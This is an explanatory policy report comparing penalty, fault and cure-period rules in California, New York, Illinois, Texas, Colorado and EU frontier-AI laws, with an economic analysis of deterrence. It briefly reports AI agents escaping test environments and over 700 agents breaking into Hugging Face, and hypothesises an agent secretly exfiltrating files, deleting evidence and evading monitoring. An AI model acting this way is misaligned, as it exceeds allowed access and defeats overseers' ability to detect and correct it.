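In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, proposed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have let the state penalise developers whose models caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum penalty would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first offence and 30 percent for later ones. SB 53 instead requires developers to publish, report and keep promises. Of these duties, only the duty to report certain incidents depends on a model having hurt anyone.

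The first penalty clause that the committee considered in July left the dollar amounts blank, but allowed a different maximum for "willful or reckless" violations. The committee's amendments replaced it with three tiers, which depended on whether the developer knew of the violation and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The enacted law has a single maximum:

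| Type of violation | Maximum under the July amendments | Maximum as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no material danger | $10,000, with a 30-day cure period for a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing, no material danger | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Unknowing, material danger | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, material danger, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, material danger, later times | $10 million | $1 million |

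The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the change as a reduction in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is accurate only for a developer that repeatedly and knowingly endangers people. The maximum stayed the same for a first knowing and dangerous violation and rose for anything less serious. For a harmless, unknowing mistake it rose a hundredfold, to $1 million, although a court that considers severity is unlikely to impose close to that amount.

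The change also removed much of the attorney general's burden of proof. Under the July amendments, a penalty above $100,000 required proof that the developer knew of the violation and that the violation created a material danger. The enacted law lets the attorney general ask for $1 million without proving either.

In the earlier example, the developer filed its report 40 days late, on the thirtieth day after notice, just within the July cure period. Under the July amendments, it would have paid nothing for a first violation if staff had honestly believed that the report had already been sent and the delay had created no material danger. If executives had held the report back, the developer would have faced a penalty of up to $100,000, or up to $1 million if the delay had created a material danger. Under the enacted law, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million in all of these cases.

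The July amendments would also have treated a missing or late document as cured once the developer published or submitted it, even after the legal deadline. If a court accepted that an incident report was a document, the attorney general could not have argued that a late report was an incurable breach because the state had gone 40 days without the information.

In September, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the bill no longer gave companies a right to cure and imposed a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, so that the law would focus on "compliance and not punishment". They also argued that a developer may not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. The law partly addresses this last objection by letting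 developers amend their reports if they learn more after filing.

The Legislature did not add a cure period. Lawmakers had seen a draft with one and a request for a longer one, so a developer would struggle to persuade a court that the omission was an oversight. The attorney general can choose to warn a developer before suing, but the developer has no right to a warning.

### Do these laws reward vague frameworks?

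A developer can break its framework only if the framework contains a definite commitment, which may encourage developers to promise as little as possible. Suppose one developer promises to run a security test before every internal launch, while a competitor promises to test "where appropriate". If both launch a model without testing it, the first owes up to $1 million, while the second can argue that it decided a test was not appropriate.

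Strict penalties make this problem worse because a developer can be fined for breaking a specific promise through an honest mistake, which couldn't happen if the state had to prove that the breach was knowing. A cautious lawyer will therefore want to remove specific promises or add the word "reasonable" to them. If the developer promises only reasonable care, the attorney general must prove negligence to show a breach, even though the penalty is nominally strict.

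The laws require more than an honest framework. A framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to critical safety incidents and the risks of internal use. If a developer leaves one out, its framework does not comply, and the attorney general can seek a penalty for that alone. A developer that weakens its framework in an important way must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so customers, journalists and competitors can see what it removed.

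This reply is weaker in California than in New York. In California, the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, and "we test where appropriate" arguably does that. The July version required a description "in specific detail", and the three business groups wrote in September that they appreciated the change in the level of detail. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, so its attorney general has a better argument that a vague promise does not comply.

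The July version of SB 53 also had a more direct remedy. From 2030, independent auditors would have reported any part of a developer's safety plan that was not "stated clearly enough to determine" whether the developer had complied. The Legislature dropped the audit requirement before passing the bill, though Illinois has since required annual audits.

Some supporters thought the greater danger was having no enforceable commitments. Anthropic, a frontier developer that the law regulates, told the California Legislature that without SB 53, companies could face growing incentives to weaken their safety and disclosure programs to compete. That is a good reason to make frameworks binding, but a binding framework can still be vague. Requiring proof of intent would not fix this, since a company that promised to test "where appropriate" would still have promised almost nothing. A duty to make specific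 commitments, with someone checking that companies comply, would address the vagueness more directly.

### Where the laws stand in late 2026

Only California's law is in force in late 2026, and its penalty clause has been in the state's code since 1 January. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and will publish anonymized summaries of them every year, but the first is not due until 1 January 2027. The attorney general has to sue over a missing report but depends on that office's files to learn whether it arrived. The July version of the bill would have sent the reports directly to the attorney general. In Illinois, they will go to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

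New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers must register from November. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. The statement must name the developer's major owners and three contacts, one of whom is responsible for receiving the state's inquiries. The regulator will therefore know whom to notify, and a company will find it harder to claim that a notice never reached the right person. The state can also check its own files for a missing statement, without access to the developer's systems.

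Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), or on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement takes effect a year later. Before he signed it, Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* reported that the bill would also require disclosure statements and fees like New York's. At the signing ceremony, Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul, who will enforce the law, said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", but called it "a beginning step".

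## Which AI laws allow time to correct a breach or require fault before a fine?

AI laws in Texas and Colorado usually give a company 60 days to correct a breach before the attorney general can sue. Texas also requires proof of intent for most violations, while Colorado does not. The European Union gives no right to a cure period, but it can fine a developer of general-purpose AI models only for an intentional or negligent breach. California and New York can fine companies for most breaches of their frontier AI laws without proving fault or giving a warning.

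The Texas and Colorado laws mainly cover how AI systems treat the public, and neither requires frontier developers to report safety incidents. They are useful for comparison because they combine fault, notice and cure in nearly opposite ways.

### Texas gives intentional violators 60 days

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime. It also prohibits developing or deploying one with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. If a hiring tool rejects older applicants at twice the normal rate, the attorney general therefore needs further evidence, such as an instruction to screen them out. The prohibitions have applied since 1 January 2026, according to the state code.

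Some prohibitions require even more. A company breaks the rule on constitutional rights only if it acted with the "sole intent" of infringing them, and the rule on unlawful sexual deepfakes uses the same phrase. A company that built a deepfake generator could argue that it also intended the product for lawful uses. A few duties don't mention intent. For example, health care providers must tell patients when they use AI to treat them.

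Enforcement works as follows:

1. A consumer complains through the attorney general's website. The complaint allows the attorney general to demand information from the company, including the system's purpose, known limitations and safeguards.
2. If the attorney general concludes that the company has violated the act, he must notify it in writing and name the provisions involved.
3. The company has 60 days to correct the violation. It must also send a written statement that it has done so, with supporting documents, and change its internal policies to prevent another violation.
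4. If the company does not do all this, the attorney general can sue for a penalty, a court order or both.

The size of the penalty depends on whether the company could have corrected the violation:

| Type of violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Curable, but not corrected in time | $10,000 to $12,000 |
| Breach of the written statement to the attorney general | $10,000 to $12,000 |
| Incurable | $80,000 to $200,000 |
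| Continuing | $2,000 to $40,000 per day |

A company that ignores a notice can owe far more than $12,000 because of the daily penalty. If its violation continues for 100 days, it could owe between $200,000 and $4 million. The act doesn't specify whether days before the notice or within the cure period count toward the daily penalty.

The act also doesn't define what it means to cure a violation. Suppose a company deliberately designs a chatbot to encourage self-harm, and a user injures himself. After receiving notice, the company switches the chatbot off and rewrites its policies. It would argue that the violation was the chatbot's design, which it has corrected, so the attorney general cannot sue. The attorney general would reply that the violation was incurable because nobody can undo the injury. The company owes nothing if the court accepts its argument, and at least $80,000 otherwise.

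The 60-day wait applies even to violations that cannot be corrected. The attorney general may not "bring an action" during that time, which seems to rule out asking a court under this act to shut the chatbot down. The act has no emergency exception like the one for toxic pollutants in the landfill case, although the attorney general might be able to use another law.

It is strange to combine this cure period with a requirement of intent. A company that accidentally releases a harmful chatbot hasn't violated the prohibition, so it has no violation to correct. The 60 days mostly benefit companies that broke the law on purpose, and the usual argument for a cure period, that honest companies make mistakes, doesn't apply to them. There is also no exception for repeat violators, so a second violation appears to start another 60 days.

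A company also isn't liable if it discovers its own violation through feedback, through testing or by following a state agency's guidelines. Discovery through internal review counts too if the company substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The text doesn't require the company to correct or report the violation. Read literally, the defence would protect a company that continued a violation for months after discovering it. A court could reject that reading, because the act requires courts to interpret it broadly to serve its purposes, which include protecting people from known risks.

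The act would do little about breaches inside a frontier developer. The attorney general cannot seek a penalty over an AI system that "has not been deployed", and it is unclear whether internal use counts as deployment. The attorney general also needs a consumer complaint before demanding information, and consumers rarely see what happens on a developer's own computers.

### Colorado denies a cure period to knowing violators

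The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates software that influences important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Its main requirements apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. For example, a landlord who uses software to score apartment applicants must tell them about it beforehand and explain its role within 30 days of rejecting someone. Rejected applicants can ask the landlord to correct inaccurate data and have a person reconsider the decision, where that is commercially reasonable.

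A landlord who fails to send an explanation violates the act even if the failure was neither intentional nor careless. The penalty can reach $20,000 per violation under the state's consumer protection law, according to National Law Review. If a court treated each missing explanation as a separate violation, a landlord who rejected 500 applicants without sending explanations could face up to $10 million in penalties.

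Before suing, the attorney general must decide whether the company can still correct the violation. If so, he must send notice, and the company has 60 days from receiving it to correct the violation. If he decides it can't, he can sue without waiting. In Texas, by contrast, the attorney general must wait 60 days in every case, and a court decides later whether the violation could have been corrected.

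The attorney general can also refuse a cure period if he "can demonstrate" that the company violated the act knowingly, or if it did so repeatedly. A company can therefore be penalized for a violation it didn't know about, but if it did know, it can lose the right to avoid the penalty by correcting the violation. If the landlord's compliance officer forgot to switch on the explanations, the landlord gets 60 days to correct the problem, but if she left them off to save money, the attorney general can sue at once. If he has only weak evidence that she left them off deliberately, he can give notice and still sue if the landlord does nothing.

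A company may also correct a violation that comes to light only during a lawsuit. If it does so within 60 days of written notice, the court may reduce the penalty but doesn't have to.

Until 1 January 2030, Colorado's attorney general must give companies notice and time to cure a violation before suing, if a cure is possible, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a summary of the act. From January 2028, the attorney general must also report every year on how many cure periods the office offered and how many companies failed to meet them. This duty expires with the cure period, so legislators will get only two reports, in 2028 and 2029. The reports may show whether companies correct violations when warned, but not how many violations the attorney general never learned about. The legislature expected the work to need less than half of one additional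 full-time employee in the first budget year, and provided $46,190.

Like the Texas act, this act mostly doesn't cover a frontier developer's internal work. Under it, a company doesn't count as a developer if it uses its software only internally and doesn't supply it to others for important decisions.

### The defence that Colorado dropped

The 2026 act replaced Senate Bill 24-205, which was due to take effect on 30 June 2026 but never did. According to the law firm Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the earlier law would have protected a company from the attorney general if the company followed a recognized framework for managing AI risk, such as NIST's, and found and fixed the violation through adversarial testing, user feedback or internal review.

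The new act removed this defence, along with the duty for which it was most useful, the duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A company can breach this duty without realizing it, because discrimination may only appear when someone analyzes thousands of decisions. The new duties to send notices and explanations are easier to check, so the legislature may have seen less need to reward companies for looking for their own breaches. The act also dropped a duty to report to the attorney general within 90 days.

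The old defence and the new cure period reward correction at different times. Suppose a lender's internal audit in March finds that its software has not been sending explanations to rejected borrowers, and the lender fixes the software in April. Under a defence like the old one, the lender would be protected if it had also followed a recognized framework, whether or not the attorney general ever heard about the problem. The new act has no such defence. If the attorney general learns of the missing explanations in June, the lender can argue that it has already cured the violation. The attorney general could reply that the 30-day deadlines have passed and no cure is possible, which would allow him to sue without warning.

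The audit may even make the lender worse off. If the lender kept using the software for three weeks while its engineers prepared the fix, it knew about the violations during that time, so the attorney general could refuse a cure period for violations in those weeks. A competitor that never audited its software would have a better claim to the 60-day cure period, because it didn't know anything was wrong. The Texas defence avoids this problem, but it is too lenient if it protects companies that discover a violation and don't fix it.

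### The court order that suspends enforcement in Colorado

A lawsuit has made it uncertain when Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new act. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued him over the earlier law on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department asked to join on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, as Jones Walker describes. On 27 April, at both sides' request, the federal court ordered a pause on enforcement that also covers any replacement law.

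Under the pause, the attorney general cannot start an investigation or enforcement action over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The injunction would block enforcement while the case continues. Once the attorney general adopts final rules explaining the new act, xAI has 28 days to request it.

The Colorado Attorney General's Office filed draft rules on 11 August but had not adopted final ones by 26 October. Suppose it adopts them on 1 January 2027, xAI files its request on 29 January and the court refuses the injunction on 29 April. The attorney general could then enforce the act only against violations that occur after 13 May.

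The order permanently blocks these cases rather than postponing them, because it applies based on when a violation occurs, not when the attorney general acts. In the example, the attorney general could never act against the landlord for failing to send explanations in February 2027, but could act on any failures in June. The landlord could still face claims under separate anti-discrimination laws, which the order does not affect.

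The pause also leaves less time to observe how the cure period works. The cure period was due to run from January 2027 until January 2030, but the attorney general may not be able to send the first notices until well into 2027.

### How the European Union can fine a developer

In the EU, the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for companies that provide general-purpose models, through a department called the AI Office. Under *Article 101*, as published by the European Commission, it can fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" does any of four things:

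- breaks the rules that apply to it
- fails to answer a request for information or documents, or answers it incorrectly
- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for evaluation.

The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with more than €500 million in worldwide annual turnover, 3 percent of that turnover. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

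The Commission has several steps it can take before a fine:

1. **Information request.** The Commission can require documents and information, and the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.
2. **Evaluation.** The Commission, or independent experts acting for it, can test the model. It can demand access to the source code, the weights and the computers that run the model, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedure. The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, and can make the provider switch off logs that would record the tests.
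3. **Requested measures.** The Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as the European Commission's *Article 93* sets out.
4. **Commitments.** A provider can offer to reduce the risk itself, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding.
5. **Preliminary findings.** Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the provider what it believes the provider did wrong. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing.
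6. **Fine.** The provider can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The 21 days are for disputing the findings, not for correcting the breach, so a provider that corrects everything on the second day can still owe the full fine. The Commission can also impose a fine without first requesting a correction, because breaking the rules and failing to carry out a requested measure are separate grounds for a fine.

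In practice, a provider may still get time to correct a breach. The AI Office can discuss the problem first, and the Commission must take the provider's commitments into account when it sets a fine. The Commission may also close a case and reopen it if the provider breaks binding commitments or has given misleading information. This gives the Commission more control than a fixed cure period would, but gives providers less certainty.

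The Commission can also act much faster than the Texas attorney general. If there is initial evidence of a breach and the model threatens serious damage, for example to health, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

The Commission can also fine providers for breaches it discovers late. It normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, or five years from the end of a continuing breach. An information request restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. If a provider stopped breaking the rules on 1 March 2027, the Commission could first request information as late as February 2032, and further requests could extend its deadline to 1 March 2037. A provider therefore can't count on avoiding a fine by hiding a breach for two or three years.

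### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The detailed procedure took effect on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

The AI Office sent its first information requests in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks about compliance.

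In early November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. In one case, more than 700 agents running on OpenAI models worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to know how many such incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She confirmed that both companies had filed incident reports, but said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

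Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A company can't intend something it knows nothing about, so under a law that requires fault, the Commission would have to rely on negligence, for example by arguing that the company should have monitored its agents better. The Commission had not reached that stage by early November. Virkkunen described information requests as the usual first step and an investigation as a possible next one.

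### Deutsche Wohnen and the meaning of negligence

The EU's fault requirement may be easy to satisfy, judging by the European Court of Justice's ruling in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023). Deutsche Wohnen was a German property company whose group owned about 163,000 homes. In June 2017, Berlin's data protection authority found that the group was storing tenants' personal data, which could include tax and health insurance records, with no way to ensure that it deleted data it no longer needed. The authority asked the company to delete the files by the end of the year. The company replied that this was impossible for technical and legal reasons, and later promised a new storage system.

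When inspectors returned in March 2019, the company had shut down the old system but had not yet moved the data to the new one. The authority fined it about €14.4 million for an intentional breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A Berlin court threw out the fine because it read German law as requiring the authority to attribute the breach to an identified person in a position of responsibility. On appeal, a higher court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR allowed that requirement and whether it allowed strict liability.

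The Court of Justice held that an authority can fine a company under the GDPR without identifying the person responsible, and that the company is liable for breaches by anyone acting on its behalf in the course of business. But the authority must establish that the breach was intentional or negligent. The Court rejected several governments' argument that the GDPR left each country free to impose fines without fault, partly because the GDPR's list of factors for setting a fine includes whether the breach was intentional or negligent and doesn't mention liability without fault.

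The Court then explained that a company is sufficiently at fault to be fined if it "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", even if it didn't realize that it was breaking the GDPR. The company's management doesn't need to have taken part in the breach or known about it. The Court took both principles from competition law, and the law firm Clyde & Co's *GDPR fines* (2023) describes the result as a low threshold. Deutsche Wohnen would have found it hard to claim ignorance, since the authority had raised the problem almost a year before the GDPR began to apply. The Court left the final decision on fault to the German courts.

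The ruling is about the GDPR, so it doesn't settle what Article 101 means. But the Court would probably apply a similar test to AI developers, because the AI Act uses the same words, "intentionally or negligently", and the Court has already extended this test from competition law to privacy law.

If it does, having knowledge scattered among employees will protect a developer much less in the EU than before American courts that reject collective knowledge. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose employees each knew only part of what happened with the crashed security test, also broke the AI Act by launching the model. The Commission wouldn't have to find one employee who knew everything. It could argue that a company that promises a test before every launch and controls its own launches could not be unaware that it was launching a model without the test.

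The requirement would matter more if a model concealed what it was doing. Suppose an agent secretly copies files to an outside server and deletes the evidence, and a well-designed monitoring system misses the copying. The developer could argue that it could not have known. The Commission would then have to show what better monitoring would have caught, which requires technical evidence and probably access to the model. A strict penalty would avoid that dispute, but it might punish a developer that had done everything it reasonably could.

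### Orders to correct before a fine

In some countries, the government orders a company to correct a breach rather than relying on a fixed cure period. South Korea's AI Basic Act lets the government issue such orders, and the government has promised a grace period before it starts imposing fines. Chinese regulators have traditionally ordered a company to correct a breach and fined it if it refused, although recent amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law allow immediate fines for some breaches.

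When a regulator can fine a company only for disobeying an order, it rarely has to argue about fault, because a company that ignores an order can hardly claim ignorance. But the regulator must discover the breach early enough for an order to be useful. If a developer has already filed an incident report 40 days late, an order to file it achieves nothing, and the regulator cannot fine the developer for the delay.

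### The laws compared

| Law | Fault needed | Notice needed | Time to cure | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Intent, for most prohibitions | Yes, for every violation | 60 days | $12,000 if curable, $200,000 if incurable, $40,000 per day if continuing |
| Colorado, from 2027 | None for the main duties | Yes, unless a cure is impossible or the violation was knowing or repeated | 60 days, until 2030 | $20,000 per violation |
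| EU, general-purpose models | Intent or negligence | Preliminary findings, with at least 21 days to reply | No right to any | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, frontier models | None, except for false statements | No | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York, frontier models, from 2027 | None, except for false statements | No | None | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

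## How does each design change the developer's incentive to comply?

In the economic theory of law enforcement, a company that cares only about money breaks a rule if it saves more by doing so than it expects to pay in penalties. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) traces this idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham and credits the economist Gary Becker with formalizing it in 1968. The theory implies that a fine that requires proof of intent must be much larger than a strict one to deter the same deliberate breach. If a developer can cure its first breach without penalty, no fine can remove the incentive to commit it.

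### The fine needed to deter a breach

Let *c* be what a developer saves each quarter by not complying, *p* the detection probability per quarter and *F* the fine. Assume for now that the regulator finds a breach in the quarter when it happens or never finds it. For each quarter of breach, the developer then expects to pay *p* times *F*, so a strict penalty deters it if

*pF* ≥ *c*.

Suppose a developer has promised to run security tests before every internal launch, and the tests cost $5 million a quarter. If it skips them, the regulator has a 10 percent chance of finding out. A strict penalty must be more than $50 million to make testing the cheaper choice, because a 10 percent chance of a $50 million penalty costs the developer $5 million on average.

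Under an intent-based penalty, the attorney general also has to prove that the developer skipped the tests on purpose. If *q* is the chance of proving this about a developer that really did, the condition becomes

*pqF* ≥ *c*.

With *q* at 25 percent, the fine must be at least $200 million. The developer can also lower *q*. If its executives stop discussing launches in writing and *q* falls to 10 percent, the minimum fine rises to $500 million.

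Strict penalties also give developers a reason to prevent accidental violations, which intent-based penalties do not. Suppose a developer that intends to comply still misses its tests by mistake in 40 percent of quarters, and a $1 million checking system would reduce that to 10 percent. Under a strict penalty of $50 million, the system would save the developer more in fines, on average, than it costs. Under an intent-based penalty of any size, it would save nothing, because the developer owes nothing for accidents.

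Polinsky and Shavell would set the fine according to the harm. If skipping the tests causes an average of $8 million in harm a quarter and the developer has a one-in-ten chance of being fined, the fine should be $80 million. A developer that can test for $5 million will do so, while one that would have to spend $12 million will skip the tests and risk the fine. In their theory this is the right result, since testing would cost the second developer more than the harm it prevents. But a legislature that imposes a safety duty usually wants everyone to obey it, and nobody can reliably estimate the average harm from a rare catastrophe.

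Polinsky and Shavell also compare strict and fault-based penalties, but by fault they mean conduct below a legal standard, which is closer to negligence than to intent. In their basic model, both can produce the right behavior. To apply a strict penalty, the state needs to know only the harm, but to apply a fault-based one it must also know the company's gain. The fault-based penalty is better when punishment itself burdens society, as prison does, because people who meet the standard are never punished.

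### The free first breach

A free cure period changes the calculation completely. Suppose the developer skips its tests until it receives notice and then starts running them within the cure period. With a 10 percent chance of detection each quarter, it waits an average of 10 quarters for notice. It saves $5 million in each, so its expected saving is

*c*/*p* = $5 million / 0.1 = $50 million.

A developer that skips tests might receive notice in the first quarter, but it has a 35 percent chance of going more than 10 quarters without notice. If the cure includes running the tests it skipped in the quarter when notice arrived, the expected saving falls to $45 million. The saving is also somewhat smaller if the developer values money today more than money in three years.

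Raising the fine doesn't reduce this saving, because the developer never pays the fine. The fine only affects what the developer does after notice. At that point the developer will comply if the fine exceeds the $5 million cost of testing, so a $6 million fine works as well as a $6 billion one.

The developer gains this saving only once if it can cure without penalty only once. But if every new violation starts a new cure period, as appears to be the case in Texas, a developer could skip tests again after each cure and wait for the next notice.

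Colorado closes part of this gap by denying a cure period to knowing violators. A developer that plans to wait for notice is violating the law knowingly, so it loses the chance to cure without penalty, but only if the attorney general can prove that it knew. If he succeeds in a quarter of cases, the necessary fine is again $200 million. In effect, he has to prove knowledge only against companies that cure after receiving a notice, while those that ignore one are strictly liable.

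| Design | Condition for deterring a deliberate breach | Fine needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, no cure | *pF* ≥ *c* | $50 million |
| Strict, cure halves the fine | *pF*/2 ≥ *c* | $100 million |
| Intent-based, no cure | *pqF* ≥ *c* | $200 million |
| Strict, free cure except for knowing violators | *pqF* ≥ *c* | $200 million |
| Strict or intent-based, free cure for everyone | None | No fine is enough |

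### What a $1 million maximum can deter

If a violation has a 10 percent chance of being detected, California's $1 million maximum penalty becomes an expected penalty of at most $100,000, so it deters only violations that save the developer less than that. The developer in the example would skip its tests even if it were certain to be caught, because it would pay $1 million to save $5 million.

The attorney general would need 50 untested launches a quarter to reach the necessary $50 million, even if each launch counted as a separate violation. New York's $3 million maximum for later violations raises the expected penalty to $300,000 for each later violation.

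The maximum is more effective for duties that are cheap to perform. Filing an incident report might cost $20,000 in staff time, far less than the $100,000 expected penalty. If the law required proof of intent and the attorney general could prove it in a quarter of cases, the expected penalty would be $25,000, barely more than the cost of the report. However, the consequences of a report, such as an investigation or a delayed launch, often cost more than filing it. A developer that expects those consequences to cost $5 million has the same incentive to break the law as one that skips its tests.

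The European Union's maximum fine is high enough to change these results. The company in the earlier example faced a maximum of €600 million. If 10 percent of violations are detected, its expected fine is up to €60 million, or up to €15 million if the Commission can prove intent or negligence in only a quarter of the detected violations. A high maximum can therefore make up for a fault requirement, provided the Commission is willing to impose fines near it.

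A legislature can reach the same expected penalty with a large fine and a low chance of detection or a small fine and a high chance. For example, a $500 million fine with a 1 percent chance of detection deters as well as a $10 million fine with a 50 percent chance. Because inspections cost money and fines don't, the fine should be as large as the violator can pay in the simplest version of Polinsky and Shavell's model. They add that many scholars consider this unrealistic, and that the result changes if violators dislike risk. California has set a low maximum fine for breaches that are often hard to detect, and that combination deters least.

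### Daily penalties from the breach or from notice

For a continuing violation, a daily penalty that runs from the start of the breach can solve much of the detection problem. The developer saves $5 million every 90 days, or about $56,000 a day. If it owes slightly more than that for every day of the breach, it cannot gain by waiting. The penalty slightly exceeds the savings whether the breach is discovered after three quarters, when the developer has saved $15 million, or after five years, when it has saved $100 million. The detection probability no longer matters, because the penalty grows for as long as the breach goes undetected.

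The daily penalty works only if the regulator eventually discovers the breach and can prove when it began. If half of all breaches were never discovered, the penalty would have to double to about $112,000 a day. The incentive would also be weaker if there were a time limit on penalizing old violations, or if a developer could stop the breach and delete the evidence before anyone noticed.

If the daily penalty instead runs from notice, the developer has a reason to correct the breach quickly but keeps everything it saved before then. The expected saving is still $50 million, whatever the daily rate. A cure period that only stops the daily penalty from accruing therefore weakens deterrence much less than one that also cancels the penalty for the days before notice.

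The Texas maximum of $40,000 a day comes to $3.6 million a quarter. That would not give the developer in the example enough incentive to comply, even if the days before notice counted toward the penalty.

### Why warnings can still make sense

These results don't explain why so many regulators give warnings. Warnings can help when companies don't know the rules, regulators make mistakes or enforcement money runs out. Economic models of enforcement usually assume that none of these things happens. Public Citizen's *Do administrative agency warnings encourage compliance with the law?* summarizes an article by Delcianna Winders, who observes that such models suggest warnings have no role in motivating compliance.

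**Mistaken accusations.** Suppose a developer that runs all its tests still has a 2 percent chance each quarter of being fined because the regulator misreads its records. Testing then reduces its chance of a fine from 10 percent to 2 percent rather than to zero, so the fine has to rise from $50 million to $62.5 million to deter a breach. A compliant developer would also pay an average of $1.25 million a quarter in fines. Notice gives it a chance to show that it ran the tests.

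*The use of warnings when intended and measured emissions differ* (Rousseau, 2005) models this problem for polluters. In its example, factories are allowed to emit up to 100 tons of carbon dioxide, but one inspection in five measures emissions as 10 percent higher than they are. If the regulator uses only fines, factories that can reduce emissions cheaply cut them to about 91 tons, so that even an inflated measurement is within the limit. If a first small violation brings only a warning, these factories emit 100 tons, as the law intended. But many factories with higher reduction costs then emit 110 tons instead of 100, because they expect only a warning.

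Rousseau estimated that warnings increased total welfare by 7.6 percent in this example, assuming that avoiding a ton of emissions was worth €5. If it was worth €10, fines alone did better unless every wrongful fine cost society more than €2,879. The case for warnings weakens as violations become more harmful, which matters for a law about catastrophic risk. In Rousseau's model, the regulator also fines large violations immediately, so her results don't support letting developers fix every breach without a penalty. A later version, *The use of warnings in the presence of errors* (Rousseau 2009), found that warnings improve welfare when measurement errors are small, although more violators go unpunished.

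**Unclear rules.** A fine cannot deter a breach that a developer doesn't know it is committing. If a developer honestly misunderstands which kinds of deception by a model count as a critical safety incident, the attorney general can use a notice to explain how the office reads the law. But a letter to every developer, like the FTC's notices, would provide the same information without excusing anyone's first breach. Individual notices are most useful for questions that nobody thought to answer in advance.

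When a developer is willing to fix an accidental breach, a notice letter costs both sides less than a lawsuit. *Cooperation deterrence and the ecology of regulatory enforcement* describes when a cooperative approach works better than strict punishment. One condition is that companies care enough about their future dealings with the regulator to give up the short-term gains from evasion.

A regulator can also use leniency to bargain. *Regulatory Dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) suggests that the EPA may tolerate some violations to get better compliance elsewhere. Similarly, an attorney general might overlook a late report if the developer agreed to improve its monitoring. But this requires discretion. If the statute gives every developer a right to cure violations without penalty, the attorney general has nothing to offer in return.

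**Limited budgets.** The most surprising argument for warnings comes from Nyborg and Telle (2003), in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, who show that punishing every violator can cause a regulator to lose control. Their example works as follows:

1. A thousand firms each have to pay $20,000 a year to comply. The regulator has $100,000 a year for prosecutions, and every $1 it spends on a case produces $2 in penalties.
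2. To make a violation cost a firm $20,000, the regulator must spend $10,000 on the case. It can therefore afford to punish 10 firms properly.
3. Every firm tries to comply, but each has a 0.8 percent chance of violating by mistake. On average, eight firms do so.
4. In some years, more than 10 firms make a mistake. The regulator spreads its budget too thinly, and the penalty falls below the cost of complying.
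5. The other firms notice that violating was cheaper, so the next year they all violate. The budget then buys a penalty of only $200 per firm, and the regulator cannot recover without far more money.

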